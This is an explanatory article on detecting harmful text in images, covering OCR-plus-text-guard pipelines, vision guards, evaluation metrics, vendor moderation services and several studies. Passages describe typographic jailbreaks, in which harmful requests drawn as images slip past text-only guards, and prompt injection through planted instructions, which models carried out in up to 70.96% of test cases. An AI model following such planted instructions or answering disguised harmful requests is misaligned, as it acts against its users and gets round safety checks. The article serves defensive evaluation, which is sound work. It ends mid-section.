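# Harmful Text Inside Images: Optical Character Recognition and Vision Guards in Content Moderation

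## Harmful text in images and the systems that check it

Content moderation means checking what people post, send or generate against a set of rules and acting on violations. Social networks, games, messaging services and AI assistants use software to check most content and people to review some of the doubtful cases. Much of this software works on typed text, but words can also appear in images such as screenshots, memes, photographed notes and pictures made by image generators. An image that conveys its message through text in its pixels is called a typographic image. A filter that would block the same words if they were typed may miss them in an image because it receives no text to check.

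### One sentence, posted twice

In a simplified example, the tenants of a block of flats share an online notice board. Anyone can post, but only the manager can set house rules, so the software holds any post that states a rule until the manager reviews it. These posts stand in for the harmful messages, such as threats or slurs, that a real platform would look for. A tenant submits the post "No bicycles in the stairwell".

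The post enters a moderation pipeline, the series of checks that content goes through before it reaches anyone. A simple pipeline has four steps. First, the software separates the typed text from the attached files. Second, a text-only guard, a safety classifier that receives typed text and no pixels, scores the text for each category the operator cares about, in this case "states a rule". Third, an image classifier scores the attachments for its own categories, typically nudity and violence. Finally, the software compares the scores with its thresholds and publishes the post, blocks it or passes it to a person. The text-only guard gives the typed rule a high score, and the manager finds the post in her queue.

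The next day the tenant writes the same sentence in a notes app and posts a screenshot of it without a caption. The sorting step produces one image file and an empty text field. The text-only guard scores the empty field, and the image classifier scores a white rectangle with some dark marks and no nudity or violence. Both scores are low, so the software publishes the post, and every tenant who opens the board can read the rule as easily as the day before.

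The words in the image were lost at the sorting step, before any classifier ran. Because the guard never received them, a more accurate text classifier would not have helped, and a stricter threshold would have held up more typed posts and still let this one through. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested text-only guards on images in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, and for the same reason the guards blocked none of the images, harmful or harmless.

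Commercial tools have the same gap. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that accepts text and images and returns a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories. Six of these cover images: violence, graphic violence, sexual content and three kinds of self-harm content. The documentation labels the other seven, which include harassment, hate and advice on illicit acts, "Text only", and an image sent without text scores 0 on all of them. A screenshot of an insult therefore gets a harassment score of 0. Developers can't tell from the scores alone whether a category was clean or unchecked, but the service also returns a field that lists which input types each score covers.

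### Why a nudity detector says little about a page of words

The notice board's classifier received the screenshot's pixels but still missed the rule. Classifiers of this kind learn from labelled examples. If the examples are photographs with and without naked bodies or wounds, training rewards sensitivity to skin, posture, blood and weapons, but not the ability to tell one letter from another. "No bicycles in the stairwell" and "Bicycles in the stairwell" make nearly identical images. Similarly, a nudity detector gives a low score to both a page with a threat on it and a page with a recipe. The score is correct for both pages, but it doesn't measure what the text means.

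Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, had five image generators draw offensive words and ran detectors on the results. One detector, built to find unsafe scenes, flagged between 6.40% and 16.24% of the images, depending on the generator. The safety filter associated with the generator Stable Diffusion flagged 27.45% to 46.45%. Detoxify, a classifier of toxic text, flagged all of the same words when they were typed.

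The generators differ in how well they spell, so some of the misses may be garbled words, but that cannot explain most of the gap. On FLUX, which rendered text best of the five, the better of the two visual filters still passed more than half of the pictures. Kumar and colleagues attribute that filter's partial success to CLIP, the model it is built on, which gained some ability to recognise written words from training on a vast number of captioned images. An image classifier can thus be sensitive to text by accident, but an operator has little reason to count on it.

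### Who reads the text

The problem arises in three places, and they differ in who is at the other end.

Microsoft's *Community Sift Now Supports Optical Character Recognition (OCR)* (2024) announces a new feature in a moderation product that game companies use. It describes players who put abusive words on their avatars' clothing or in pictures they send one another. Microsoft argues that object-detection software will probably miss these words. The product now uses OCR to find text in an image and convert it to characters, which it can then check against the existing text policy. The announcement comes from the vendor and gives no figures for what the feature catches.

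Moderation systems can also remove harmless posts when they fail to read the text in an image. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture to Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer, with a Portuguese title and eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Facebook's rules allowed nudity for this purpose, but an automated system removed the post because it failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in the image. The Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, overturned the removal and recommended better detection of text laid over images. *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, published by Meta, as Facebook's owner is now called, reports that the company introduced an improved check in July 2021. Over 30 days in 2023, the change helped to send 2,500 posts to human reviewers that the older system would have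 removed. This is Meta's own figure, and it is hard to say how much of the problem it covers without knowing how many posts were still wrongly removed.

AI assistants that accept images run on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They can treat a question in a screenshot much as they would a typed one, and the harm then lies in the answer. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, the safety document for the version of GPT-4 that could take images, addressed this problem in 2023. People had long shared jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to bypass its safety training, and OpenAI had searched for them with text-based methods that were infeasible for screenshots. The company converted a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether old weaknesses reappeared when the prompts were sent as images. As one safeguard, it ran incoming images through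 an OCR tool and calculated moderation scores on the extracted text, in addition to checking the typed prompt. Unlike a notice board, an assistant may also refuse a request that it has read correctly.

With image generators, the request is usually typed and the harmful words appear in the output image, where the user and anyone they show it to will read them. This was a small worry when generators could barely spell. Kumar and colleagues found that every model they tested would draw offensive words, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists dense text as one of the areas where its generator had become much better.

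The pipeline for a generator accordingly has checks at both ends. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one in some detail:

- A language model examines the request before it reaches the generator and can refuse it there.
- A separate monitor, a safety model that takes both text and images, examines everything that goes into the generator, including any picture the user wants to edit.
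- The same monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

Only the last of these covers the words as the generator actually drew them. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since added a card for version 2.6.)

How well a check must read text in images also depends on who or what will read that text. On a platform, the check must read as well as people do, and people can make out bad handwriting and odd spelling. A check that screens images for an AI assistant must read as well as the assistant's model, which may read some text better than a person does and other text worse.

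### Three things called typographic attacks

Research on this subject is harder to follow because one term, "typographic attack", covers three different problems. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) use it for all three in *Dyslexify* and credit the idea to Goh and colleagues (2021).

The original problem is mislabelling, in which someone writes "dog" on a photograph of a cat and the model reports a dog. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, printed randomly chosen wrong answers on photographs and asked vision-language models to name objects, identify colours, count things and answer common-sense questions. The added words reduced the models' performance by 42.07% on average, and more informative prompts cut the loss to 13.90%. The printed words are all harmless in themselves, but they lead the models to give wrong answers about the rest of the picture.

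In prompt injection, by contrast, someone plants instructions in content that a model reads on another person's behalf, in order to divert it from that person's task. For example, a line in a document might tell the assistant to add a paragraph its user never asked for. The words may again be ordinary, but they are an attack because the user did not authorise them. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tested this by keeping the page the same and changing only the user's permission. When the user permitted the operation, Google's Gemini carried it out every time, from both text and page images. When the user prohibited it, Gemini rarely carried it out from images.

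The same work found that giving a model text as an image can protect it against planted instructions. Across 89 test cases, the model executed the planted operation 70.96% of the time when it received the original text, 41.80% when it received an OCR transcript with recognition errors, and 1.11% when it received the page as an image. Extracting text for a safety check is useful, but passing that text to the assistant as part of its input may cause it to follow an instruction it would not have followed from the image.

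Content moderation also has to deal with images in which the words themselves are the harm, such as an abusive message or a request that the assistant ought to refuse. Catching a threat in a screenshot requires a model that reads as well as possible, whereas a model can be protected against misleading labels by making it read less. Hufe and colleagues defend CLIP in this way by finding the small set of internal components that pass on information about written words and switching them off. This raised accuracy by up to 22.06% on photographs with misleading labels and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. They call the resulting models dyslexic and recommend them where the danger of manipulation outweighs the usefulness of reading.

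### How to count what a check catches

Four measures recur in the evidence, and a small real example shows how they can pull apart. *KidsNanny* (2026), which presents a moderation pipeline for children's safety, includes a test on 44 images whose safety depends mainly on the words in them. One of the systems it tested for comparison was ShieldGemma-2, a vision guard from Google. A vision guard is a safety classifier that receives the image itself, with or without typed text, and this one has no separate OCR step. The published percentages imply these counts:

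| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful images | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Harmless images | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Total | 35 | 9 | 44 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that a check flags (21 of 25, or 84%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (21 of 35, or 60%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags (14 of 19, or about 74%).

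ShieldGemma-2 did only slightly better on this small set than a check that flags every image, although its recall looks respectable on its own. Flagging all 44 images would give 100% recall and 57% precision. Precision also depends on how common harmful items are, and more than half of these images were harmful. On a platform where one image in a thousand is harmful, a guard with the same recall and false-positive rate would be right in roughly one flag out of 880. Forty-four images are too few to settle how good the guard is, but the same arithmetic applies to any check, and it is a reason to distrust a recall figure reported without a false-positive rate.

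The attack success rate, which applies to assistants, is the share of harmful requests that a system ends up answering. Suppose the 25 harmful images were requests to an assistant, the guard stopped 21 of them, and the assistant refused three of the remaining four. One request in 25 succeeded, so the attack success rate is 4%. The rate does not show how much the guard contributed, because an assistant that refused almost everything on its own could reach the same 4% with a useless guard.

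The result also depends on how success is judged. Zhang and colleagues use a second model to judge whether each response is harmful, and they count an empty response as a refusal. They also report a benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, which is equivalent to a classifier's false-positive rate.

Designers of these systems disagree about which component should read the text. Some would extract the words with OCR and moderate the transcript like typed text. Others would give the whole image to one vision guard to judge the words and picture together. A third group would rely on the assistant itself to recognise and refuse harmful requests, with further checks on its output.

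## Extract the words first, then moderate them

The oldest way to moderate harmful text in images is to extract it with optical character recognition (OCR) and check it with a text-only guard. Most operators already run such a guard and have fitted it to their rules, so adding OCR is a small change. *Protect* (2025) argues for a guard that takes text, images and audio directly, starting from the observation that existing guardrails are almost exclusively text-based. The same observation also supports OCR, which gives those guards the text they need.

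### From pixels to a verdict

Nothing read the words in the tenant's screenshot on the notice board. OCR software first looks for regions of the image that contain text and draws a box around each. The text may be laid over the picture, like a meme caption, or be part of the scene, like the signs and billboards that Microsoft says Community Sift, its moderation product for games, can read. If the software misses a region, the words in it are lost, because no later step searches the image again.

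A recogniser then turns the contents of each box into characters, usually with a confidence value. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells both steps as one function, which returns machine-readable text and a box for each word. This seldom goes wrong on a clean screenshot, but distorted and handwritten text is much harder.

After recognising the words, the software must put them in the right order. Suppose the screenshot had two columns, with "No bicycles / in the stairwell" on the left and "Bins go out / on Tuesday" on the right. Software that reads straight across the page would produce "No bicycles Bins go out in the stairwell on Tuesday", which gets every word right but loses the rule about bicycles. This would hardly affect a blocklist that looks for single words, but it might affect a classifier that weighs whole sentences.

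Next the pipeline joins the transcript to whatever the user typed, because a caption can change the meaning of the words in a picture. If a user posts a picture of a sign reading "No bicycles in the stairwell" and types "Found this sign on holiday", they are sharing a holiday photo, and the manager has no reason to hold it. The guard should receive both texts, with a label showing which came from the image. On a service with an AI assistant, the transcript should go only to the guard, not to the assistant, because it may contain planted instructions.

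The last two steps, scoring the text and deciding what to do with the post, are the ones the notice board already had. A blocklist, a trained classifier or a language model with a written policy can do the scoring. With OCR, an empty transcript can mean that the image has no words or that the software failed to find them, and a text guard gives both a clean score. A well-designed pipeline therefore sends an image to a person if it contains text regions that the recogniser could not read with confidence. Similarly, OpenAI warns developers that when its moderation service cannot complete a check, the response contains an error instead of scores, and the application has to look for it.

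### What an operator gains

The main attraction of this approach is that operators can reuse their existing text rules. Community Sift applies the customer's own text policy to the words in an image, and customers of AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* can check those words against their own list of prohibited terms. The design patterns that AWS publishes build on plain-text moderation. They translate all text into one language first, so the operator writes each rule only once, and they send transcripts of speech through the same workflow. If the manager of the flats adds a rule about scooters on Monday, it can apply that day to typed posts, screenshots and voice messages.

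The rules carry over less well when the transcript has mistakes. A list that matches exact strings will miss "bicycles" if one letter is wrong. Classifiers that score a whole passage tolerate more errors, though how many depends on the classifier and the length of the text.

People can also inspect the transcript. Hive's *OCR Moderation*, the documentation for a commercial service built on this design, lists the service's outputs as the location of all text in the image, a confidence score for each moderated class, and any profanity or pattern that matched. A moderator who disagrees with a decision can compare the transcript with the picture to see whether the software misread the words or misjudged them. In the case of the breast cancer post on Instagram, a blank transcript logged beside a picture with a printed title would have shown engineers that the reading step had failed. Some vision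 guards write out a rationale for their verdicts, but a moderator can't check a rationale letter by letter against the image.

The text extracted from an image can be used for several checks. *Image Analysis OCR for Data and Content Compliance* (dybe, 2024), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, describes sending it to a detector of personal information as well as to a moderation system, so that an organisation can find health records or social security numbers in pictures. The post also mentions organisations that run OCR before they upload an image to a model such as GPT-4V. If the check blocks an image, the harmful text never reaches the model and the organisation doesn't pay for the request. The check also doesn't depend on how well the developer trained the model to refuse.

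Finally, engineers can install a better OCR engine without retraining the classifier, or replace the classifier without changing the OCR engine. They still have to retest the whole chain after each change. A better OCR engine finds more text, which gives the classifier more to flag, including more harmless text. A new classifier can also change what gets flagged. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration.

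### From junk mail to chat apps

The technique is about twenty years old. In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting their sales pitches in attached images because mail filters judged the words in the subject line and body. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based on the Analysis of Text Information Embedded into Images*, proposed running OCR on the attachments and passing the extracted text to the kind of classifier already used on the rest of the mail. Volunteers wrote OCR add-ons for SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source mail filter. One of them, FuzzyOCR, accepted near matches to the words on its list, so a misread letter did not prevent a match. Spammers responded by making their images harder to read, and the same contest has since continued elsewhere.

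The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented a far larger deployment on the Chinese app WeChat. For *(Can't) Picture This*, Knockel, Ruan and colleagues (2018) posted test images to the app's social feed and checked whether an account registered in mainland China could see them. They found two filters, one that used OCR to find sensitive text and one that compared each picture with a blacklist of known images. In 2019 the group found that WeChat also filtered pictures in private chats, and that it kept fingerprints of files it had already judged so that it could block known files immediately. WeChat used these filters for political censorship, but the steps are the same for any policy, and its use of them is good evidence that OCR filtering can run on a very large platform. The studies are weaker evidence on accuracy, because outside researchers can't count how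 much harmless material the filters remove.

OpenAI brought the technique to AI assistants in 2023 with its OCR tool for GPT-4V. The company also tested the model on screenshots of requests it should refuse. With the model's own training and a separate refusal system combined, OpenAI reached its internal target of a 100% refusal rate. That figure is hard to use as evidence for OCR because it measures the combination, so it is unclear how much the OCR tool would have caught by itself.

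### Which services read the words in a picture

Three of the four large vendors now document that one of their moderation products reads text in images, and each product has limits that an operator has to plan for.

Microsoft is the most explicit about the OCR step. Its Azure service for moderating images and text together has an enableOcr setting. When a developer turns it on, the service extracts the words in the image, analyses them at the same time as the picture, and returns severity levels for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Any typed message goes into the same request, so the service also covers the joining step. It recognises at most 1,000 characters in an image, less than a full page of print, and ignores the rest. Microsoft also uses OCR in its own products. dybe reports that Purview Communication Compliance, a tool for monitoring workplace messages, extracts text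 from images in Teams chats and Exchange emails, previously a blind spot for administrators.

Amazon offers two routes. Rekognition extracts the words, and the developer builds the rest of the check. Bedrock Guardrails, a screening layer for AI models, handles the whole check, but AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* states that the filter evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image. Guardrails screens text by default, while the operator has to turn on image screening. The sample configuration applies the filters for hate, insults, sexual content and violence to images, but it applies the misconduct filter, which covers requests for help with crime, only to typed text. Developers can change this setting in the four regions where AWS offers the misconduct filter for images.

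Operators who expect long screenshots can work around both length limits by cutting the image into strips and submitting each one, or by running their own OCR tool and sending the complete transcript to a text filter. Either way, they need to measure how much text an image contains before they rely on the service's result.

Google's Model Armor, which screens the prompts and responses of AI models, added support for images later, on 25 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists inspecting both an image's visual content and the text within it among the service's tasks. However, the service does not accept a prompt that combines text and an image, so it can't assess a caption and a picture together. An operator who wants that has to extract the words from the image separately and submit them with the caption as one text. Developers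 can screen images by calling Model Armor directly, but its integrations with other Google Cloud services scan only text, except for one that also accepts documents.

OpenAI is the exception, as its moderation documentation does not mention OCR. Some of its categories apply only to text, but a developer can close much of that gap by extracting the words with a separate OCR tool and submitting the transcript as text, which OpenAI scores in all thirteen categories.

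An operator can learn from feature lists like these that a service reads text in images, but not how much harmful text it catches. Breaking recall into parts helps in estimating that.

### Two shares, multiplied

A check built on OCR catches a harmful image only if it reads the words and then flags them. Its recall is therefore a product:

recall = share read × share flagged once read

The share read is the proportion of harmful images whose transcript keeps enough of the wording to preserve the meaning. The share flagged once read is the proportion of those transcripts that the text classifier flags. If the OCR engine reads 950 of 1,000 harmful screenshots and the classifier flags 855 of those 950, the share read is 95%, the share flagged once read is 90%, and recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

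Recall can never be higher than the lower of the two shares, so an operator gains most by improving that one. If a better OCR engine raises the share read from 95% to 99%, recall rises from 85.5% to 89.1%. If a better classifier instead raises the share flagged from 90% to 99%, recall rises to 94.1%. The two improvements may cost about the same, and an operator who knows only the overall recall cannot tell which one to choose.

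The formula requires the classifier's recall to be measured on real transcripts. Recall measured on clean typed text will be too high if OCR errors confuse the classifier. The formula also assumes that the OCR engine reads either all of the text or none of it, although a transcript can lose a single word, such as the "No" in the tenant's rule, and keep the rest. It also leaves out any image classifier that runs alongside the text check. If one catches 20% of the images that the text check misses, total recall in the example becomes 85.5% + 0.20 × 14.5%, or 88.4%.

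Researchers who use OCR to measure harm face the same problem. With their work on image generators, Kumar and colleagues released ToxicBench, a benchmark that pairs 437 unsafe words with harmless alternatives. According to CISPA, the German research centre for information security, the evaluation uses OCR to extract the text from each generated picture, and a toxicity classifier then scores that text. If the OCR engine fails to read an offensive word that a person would recognise, the picture counts as clean, so a generator can look safer on this measure than it is.

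### Was the weak link the reading or the classifier?

The formula helps to interpret a result that at first seems to count against OCR. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025; first preprint 2023) studied assistants that receive prohibited requests as typographic images. As a possible defence, they ran EasyOCR, an open-source OCR package, on the images and measured an average detection success rate of 88.98%. They then tested two classifiers on the extracted text. Llama-2-Chat-7B, a general chat model from Meta that they used as a toxicity classifier, judged 40.00% harmful, and OpenAI's moderation service, as it was in early 2024, judged 30.00% harmful.

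It is not quite clear what the 40% and 30% are percentages of. The classifiers judged the extracted text, but Gong and colleagues report percentages of "the responses". The most natural reading is that they mean the texts EasyOCR extracted. Overall recall is then the share of images EasyOCR read multiplied by the share of texts the classifier flagged. They may instead have counted all the images, in which case the percentages already account for the images EasyOCR failed to read, and the classifiers did somewhat better on the text they received.

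| Classifier | Reported share | Recall, if the share is of texts read | Share flagged once read, if the reported share is of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 40% | 35.6% | 45.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 30% | 26.7% | 33.7% |

The classifier limits the results more than OCR does on both interpretations. If the shares are percentages of the texts the OCR engine read, perfect OCR would have raised the better of the two results from 35.6% to 40%, while a perfect classifier with the same OCR engine would have raised it to 89%.

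It is unclear whether the 88.98% is the proportion of images that EasyOCR read correctly or the average share of text it recovered from each image. If it is the average, many transcripts may have had gaps, and some of the classifiers' misses may be due to reading errors after all. Running the same classifiers on the original typed words would have settled this, but the OCR test includes no such comparison. It also has no false-positive rate, so the classifiers could have wrongly flagged almost any number of harmless images in reaching the 40%.

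Gong and colleagues conclude more broadly that defences around the model, such as OCR detection, are inefficient as long as the model itself remains vulnerable. Besides the low shares, they argue that people who run an open-source model can switch such checks off, and that an attacker can draw text that is hard for a checker to notice. The objection about open-source models is correct, but it doesn't apply to a hosted service, whose users have no access to the pipeline. The objection about hard-to-notice text concerns the share read, which was the better of the two shares in this test.

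The classifiers' poor results are less surprising given that a toxicity classifier responds to abusive language, while a request for help with something prohibited can be polite. At the time of the *FigStep* test, OpenAI's service had no category for advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts. The company added one in September 2024. A current text guard therefore has at least the right category for many of these requests, so the 30% is a poor guide to what OCR with a text guard would catch today. Only a new test on the same images would show how much has changed.

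### A newer pipeline on 44 images

The closest thing to such a test with a newer language model comes from a different field, children's safety. *KidsNanny* describes a pipeline with two stages. First, an image classifier and an object detector examine the pixels. Then an OCR engine extracts any words, and a language model with seven billion parameters receives those words and the names of the detected objects, but not the image itself, and returns a verdict with a short explanation.

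The developers, at a company called Vartit Technology, tested the system on the sexual category of UnsafeBench, a collection of safe and unsafe images in eleven categories. They used 1,054 images, and the results don't cover threats, hate or self-harm. Team members who had not seen the systems' outputs picked out the 44 text-dependent images. On these they compared their pipeline with ShieldGemma-2 and a second vision guard, LlavaGuard. The published percentages imply these counts:

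| System | Harmful images flagged (of 25) | Harmless images flagged (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | 25 | 8 |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 21 | 14 |
| LlavaGuard | 14 | 7 |

The pipeline with OCR caught all 25 harmful images and had higher recall (100% against 84%) and fewer false positives than ShieldGemma-2. It still flagged 8 of the 19 harmless images, a false-positive rate of 42%, which most platforms would find hard to accept.

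Twenty-five images are too few to support strong conclusions. A perfect score on them is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true recall as low as about 86%. The lead over ShieldGemma-2 comes from four images. If the two systems were equally good, four disagreements would all favor the same system about one time in eight, so the lead could be due to chance. The developers ran no significance tests and ask readers to interpret the result cautiously.

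The developers also acknowledge their conflict of interest. Vartit Technology built the product, chose the subset, ran the comparison and interpreted the results, which nobody outside the company has verified. The company withholds its training data and the names of the component models, so other researchers can't rebuild the system. They could run other guards on the same kind of subset, which the developers suggest as the reproducible part of the work.

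The figures also don't show whether reading the words produced the 25 catches. The developers published results for the first stage alone on the full set of 1,054 images, but not on the 44. On the full set, the first stage flagged 608 of the 683 harmful images and 133 harmless ones. Adding OCR and the language model changed those counts to 610 and 123. Since the net gain was only two harmful images, either the first stage had already flagged nearly all of the 25 from their pixels, or the second stage caught many of them and mistakenly cleared about as many harmful images elsewhere. *KidsNanny* calls the second stage the primary means of detection on these images. Running the first stage alone on the 44 images would test that claim.

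ShieldGemma-2's recall figures are inconsistent. Its recall of 93.56% on the full set implies about 44 missed images, but its published recall of 40% on a subset of 257 images that contain both words and significant visual content implies 93. A subset can't contain more misses than the full set, so either at least one figure is wrong or the tests used different settings. The 84% on the smaller subset may still be correct, but it comes from the same series of tests. ShieldGemma-2 is also an awkward comparison here because, as *KidsNanny* acknowledges, its makers excluded from its scope images that become unsafe through the combination of words and picture.

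The KidsNanny pipeline had a recall of 90.32% on the 257 mixed images, higher than either vision guard. Its language model received the words in each image but only a list of objects to describe the scene. A list such as "person, laptop" leaves out expressions, gestures and who the words are aimed at, which may be what makes a meme harmful.

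## Let one model judge the whole image

A vision guard judges the image directly, which removes a limitation of the KidsNanny pipeline, whose language model never received the pictures it had to judge. With a vision guard, no OCR engine can lose words before they reach the classifier, and the classifier can also use the scene around them.

The best evidence for this design is an experiment in which researchers turned 100 harmful requests into images of plain text. Two text-only guards blocked none of them, and a vision guard blocked 99. Neither text guard had an OCR step in front of it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a vision guard is better than OCR followed by a text guard.

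### Patches, tokens and a verdict

Most current vision guards are vision-language models trained further on safety examples. Software first resizes the picture to dimensions the model accepts, and the model cuts it into small square patches. If the resized picture is 896 by 896 pixels and each patch is 14 pixels wide, there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. The model turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the patch's position. The vision encoder then updates every vector using the others, so that the vector for the upright stroke of a "b" comes to reflect the round stroke next to it. Many models then merge neighbouring vectors to save computation. The results enter the language model as tokens, the units in which it also processes typed words, in one sequence with the operator's instructions and the user's message.

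Resizing happens before recognition. A phone screenshot 2,532 pixels tall shrinks almost threefold to fit into 896 pixels, and letters 42 pixels high come out at about 15, roughly the height of one patch. Smaller print may become illegible, and no later part of the model can restore it. Cutting a long page into overlapping strips avoids much of the loss but takes several passes through the model.

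This sequence has no separate reading step. The model can read because its general training paired huge numbers of images, many containing words, with text. Safety training then teaches it a policy. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage for a family of guards from the Chinese company Ant Group. The team used about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 examples with images. Several large open models labelled the examples that had no labels, and the team kept only those on which the models agreed. On an internal set labelled by people, this procedure got more than 90% of the safe-or-unsafe labels right. The team accepts that the guard will have picked up some of the labelling models' bias.

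The finished guard receives a written policy along with the content. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the rule that the content breaks. It can also give reasons, in which case it summarises the content, goes through the rules one at a time, and marks each as hit, not hit or not applicable. Doing this for every image would be slow, so the guard can first produce its one-word answer and calculate a confidence:

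confidence = p(answer) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.54 and "safe" a probability of 0.06, its confidence is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 90%. The operator sets a threshold, and the guard writes out its reasoning only when its confidence is below that threshold.

A written policy offers some of OCR's convenience, since the manager of the flats could add a sentence about scooters without retraining anything, but the guard may not always follow the new sentence. Bai and colleagues tested models on 500 examples that their default policy allowed and a newly added rule forbade. The most accurate version of SingGuard flagged 57.0% of them, against 38.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. Two other models in this comparison accept only text, so the examples probably contain few images or none. Applying a new rule to words in a picture may be harder.

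### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a sign on the tenants' notice board shows a bicycle inside a red circle with a bar across it, above the word "Stairwell". Any tenant would understand that bicycles aren't allowed in the stairwell, but OCR returns only "Stairwell". Another post might show the old rule crossed out, and the transcript could present it as still in force. In a comic strip, the position of a speech bubble shows who is talking. A vision guard receives each image as patches with positions, so training can in principle teach it what the arrangement means.

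A single model also handles unclear letters more easily. An OCR engine usually passes on only its best guess at each word, so the text guard gets no sign that another reading was almost as likely. A vision guard doesn't have to settle on a spelling, and it can use the rest of the sentence and the scene to interpret a blurred word.

Mistakes are harder to trace with a vision guard than with OCR, because engineers can't measure or replace the reading step separately. When a vision guard misses harmful text in a screenshot, the log may contain only the image and the word "safe". Engineers then can't tell from the log whether resizing made the text illegible or the model read it correctly and misjudged it.

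### The same requests, typed and drawn

In an August 2026 experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how moving words into a picture affects blocking. They took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and sent each one twice. The typed version had no image. The drawn version showed the same words as plain text on a blank canvas, without disguise or distortion, and its typed field held the same neutral sentence for all 100 requests. Before the run, they checked that the drawn version had 100 images and only one distinct typed sentence, so any difference in blocking had to come from where the words were.

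They tested three guards. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 accept only text, while GuardReasoner-VL accepts text and images and reasons before it gives a verdict. To check whether a low count meant poor accuracy, they repeated the test with two sets of harmless requests. One set was ordinary, and the other contained alarming-sounding requests that safety filters tend to block by mistake, as they might a question about killing a frozen computer program. Each figure below is the number blocked out of 100.

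| Guard | Requests sent as | Harmful | Harmless but alarming | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Typed text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Typed text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Typed text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The two text guards returned the same answer for all 300 images, from the plainly harmful to the plainly innocent. A detector that read images badly would make a mixture of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues call this blindness, since neither guard receives the picture.

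GuardReasoner-VL, by contrast, did about equally well on typed text and images. The gap between its block rates on harmful and ordinary harmless requests was 85 points for typed text and 88 for images. It also blocked 81 of 100 alarming but harmless requests shown as images, which would annoy many users. Putting the words in a picture did not cause that strictness, since the guard blocked 76 of the same requests when they were typed.

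How much harm a blind guard lets through depends on the assistant behind it. The assistant in the main test, Qwen3-VL-8B, refused most of the requests by itself. Without any guard, its attack success rate was only 3% for typed requests and 6% for drawn ones. The team therefore repeated the experiment with Pixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral that refuses much less.

| Guard in front of Pixtral | Typed requests | Drawn requests |
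|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 59% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9% | 61% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 1% | 2% |

WildGuard was a complete defence against typed requests, but it changed the success rate of drawn requests by only one point, which is within the variation between runs. GuardReasoner-VL reduced that rate from 60% to 2%. This is the strongest single result in favour of vision guards, because the team changed only the guard and the assistant had little resistance of its own to hide the difference.

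### Whose refusals are they?

A text-only guard's inability to see requests drawn in images is hard to notice when the assistant is more cautious. Zhang and colleagues also ran the drawn requests against InternVL3, another open model. The system refused all 100 requests with GuardReasoner-VL in front and 91 with a text-only guard. An operator who compared only those totals might well decide that the text-only guard was good enough.

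The team separated the guard's refusals from the assistant's without rerunning anything. When one of these guards blocks a request, it returns a fixed sentence and the assistant never receives the request, so each refusal comes from only one of them. The team counted responses that exactly matched the fixed sentence as the guard's blocks, and a second model judged which of the remaining responses were refusals. GuardReasoner-VL had produced 99 of its system's 100 refusals, while the text guard had produced none of the 91 in its system.

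They express this as a share:

guard's share = guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + assistant's refusals)

WildGuard's share of all blocks and refusals ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on what text it received. It was 0% when the request was in the image. When the request was typed but encoded in an unusual form, WildGuard made 28 to 30 blocks and the assistant made 34 to 44 refusals, so WildGuard's share was 41% to 45%. When the researchers gave WildGuard the plain request behind the encoded one, it blocked 98 of 100 and its share rose to 99%, but no deployed guard would receive that plain version. All three settings could appear in a published table as "the assistant with WildGuard". A safety figure for any guarded assistant is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the guard received and how often the assistant refused on its own.

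The share divides up the refusals a system produces but does not measure the harm it prevents, since the assistant might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. The counts of the assistant's refusals are also less reliable than the counts of blocks. The paper's appendix gives 75 refusals for InternVL3 on the drawn requests with no guard and 91 with a guard that blocked nothing, though such a guard should not have raised the number.

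### Would a transcript have done as well?

The August experiment compares a vision guard with text guards that never received the words in the images. It does not test WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 on words extracted by OCR, and according to the appendix, the finding that text guards are blind to the words does not extend to that pipeline. The omission matters because an operator choosing between designs would compare a vision guard with a pipeline that combines OCR and a text guard.

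The same group had tested a similar method a month earlier in *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, copied out all the text in an image and described anything else in one sentence, and a guard then received the result. The images presented harmful requests in six ways, some plain and some deliberately hard to read. The table shows how many percentage points the share of blocked images rose when the guard received the transcript.

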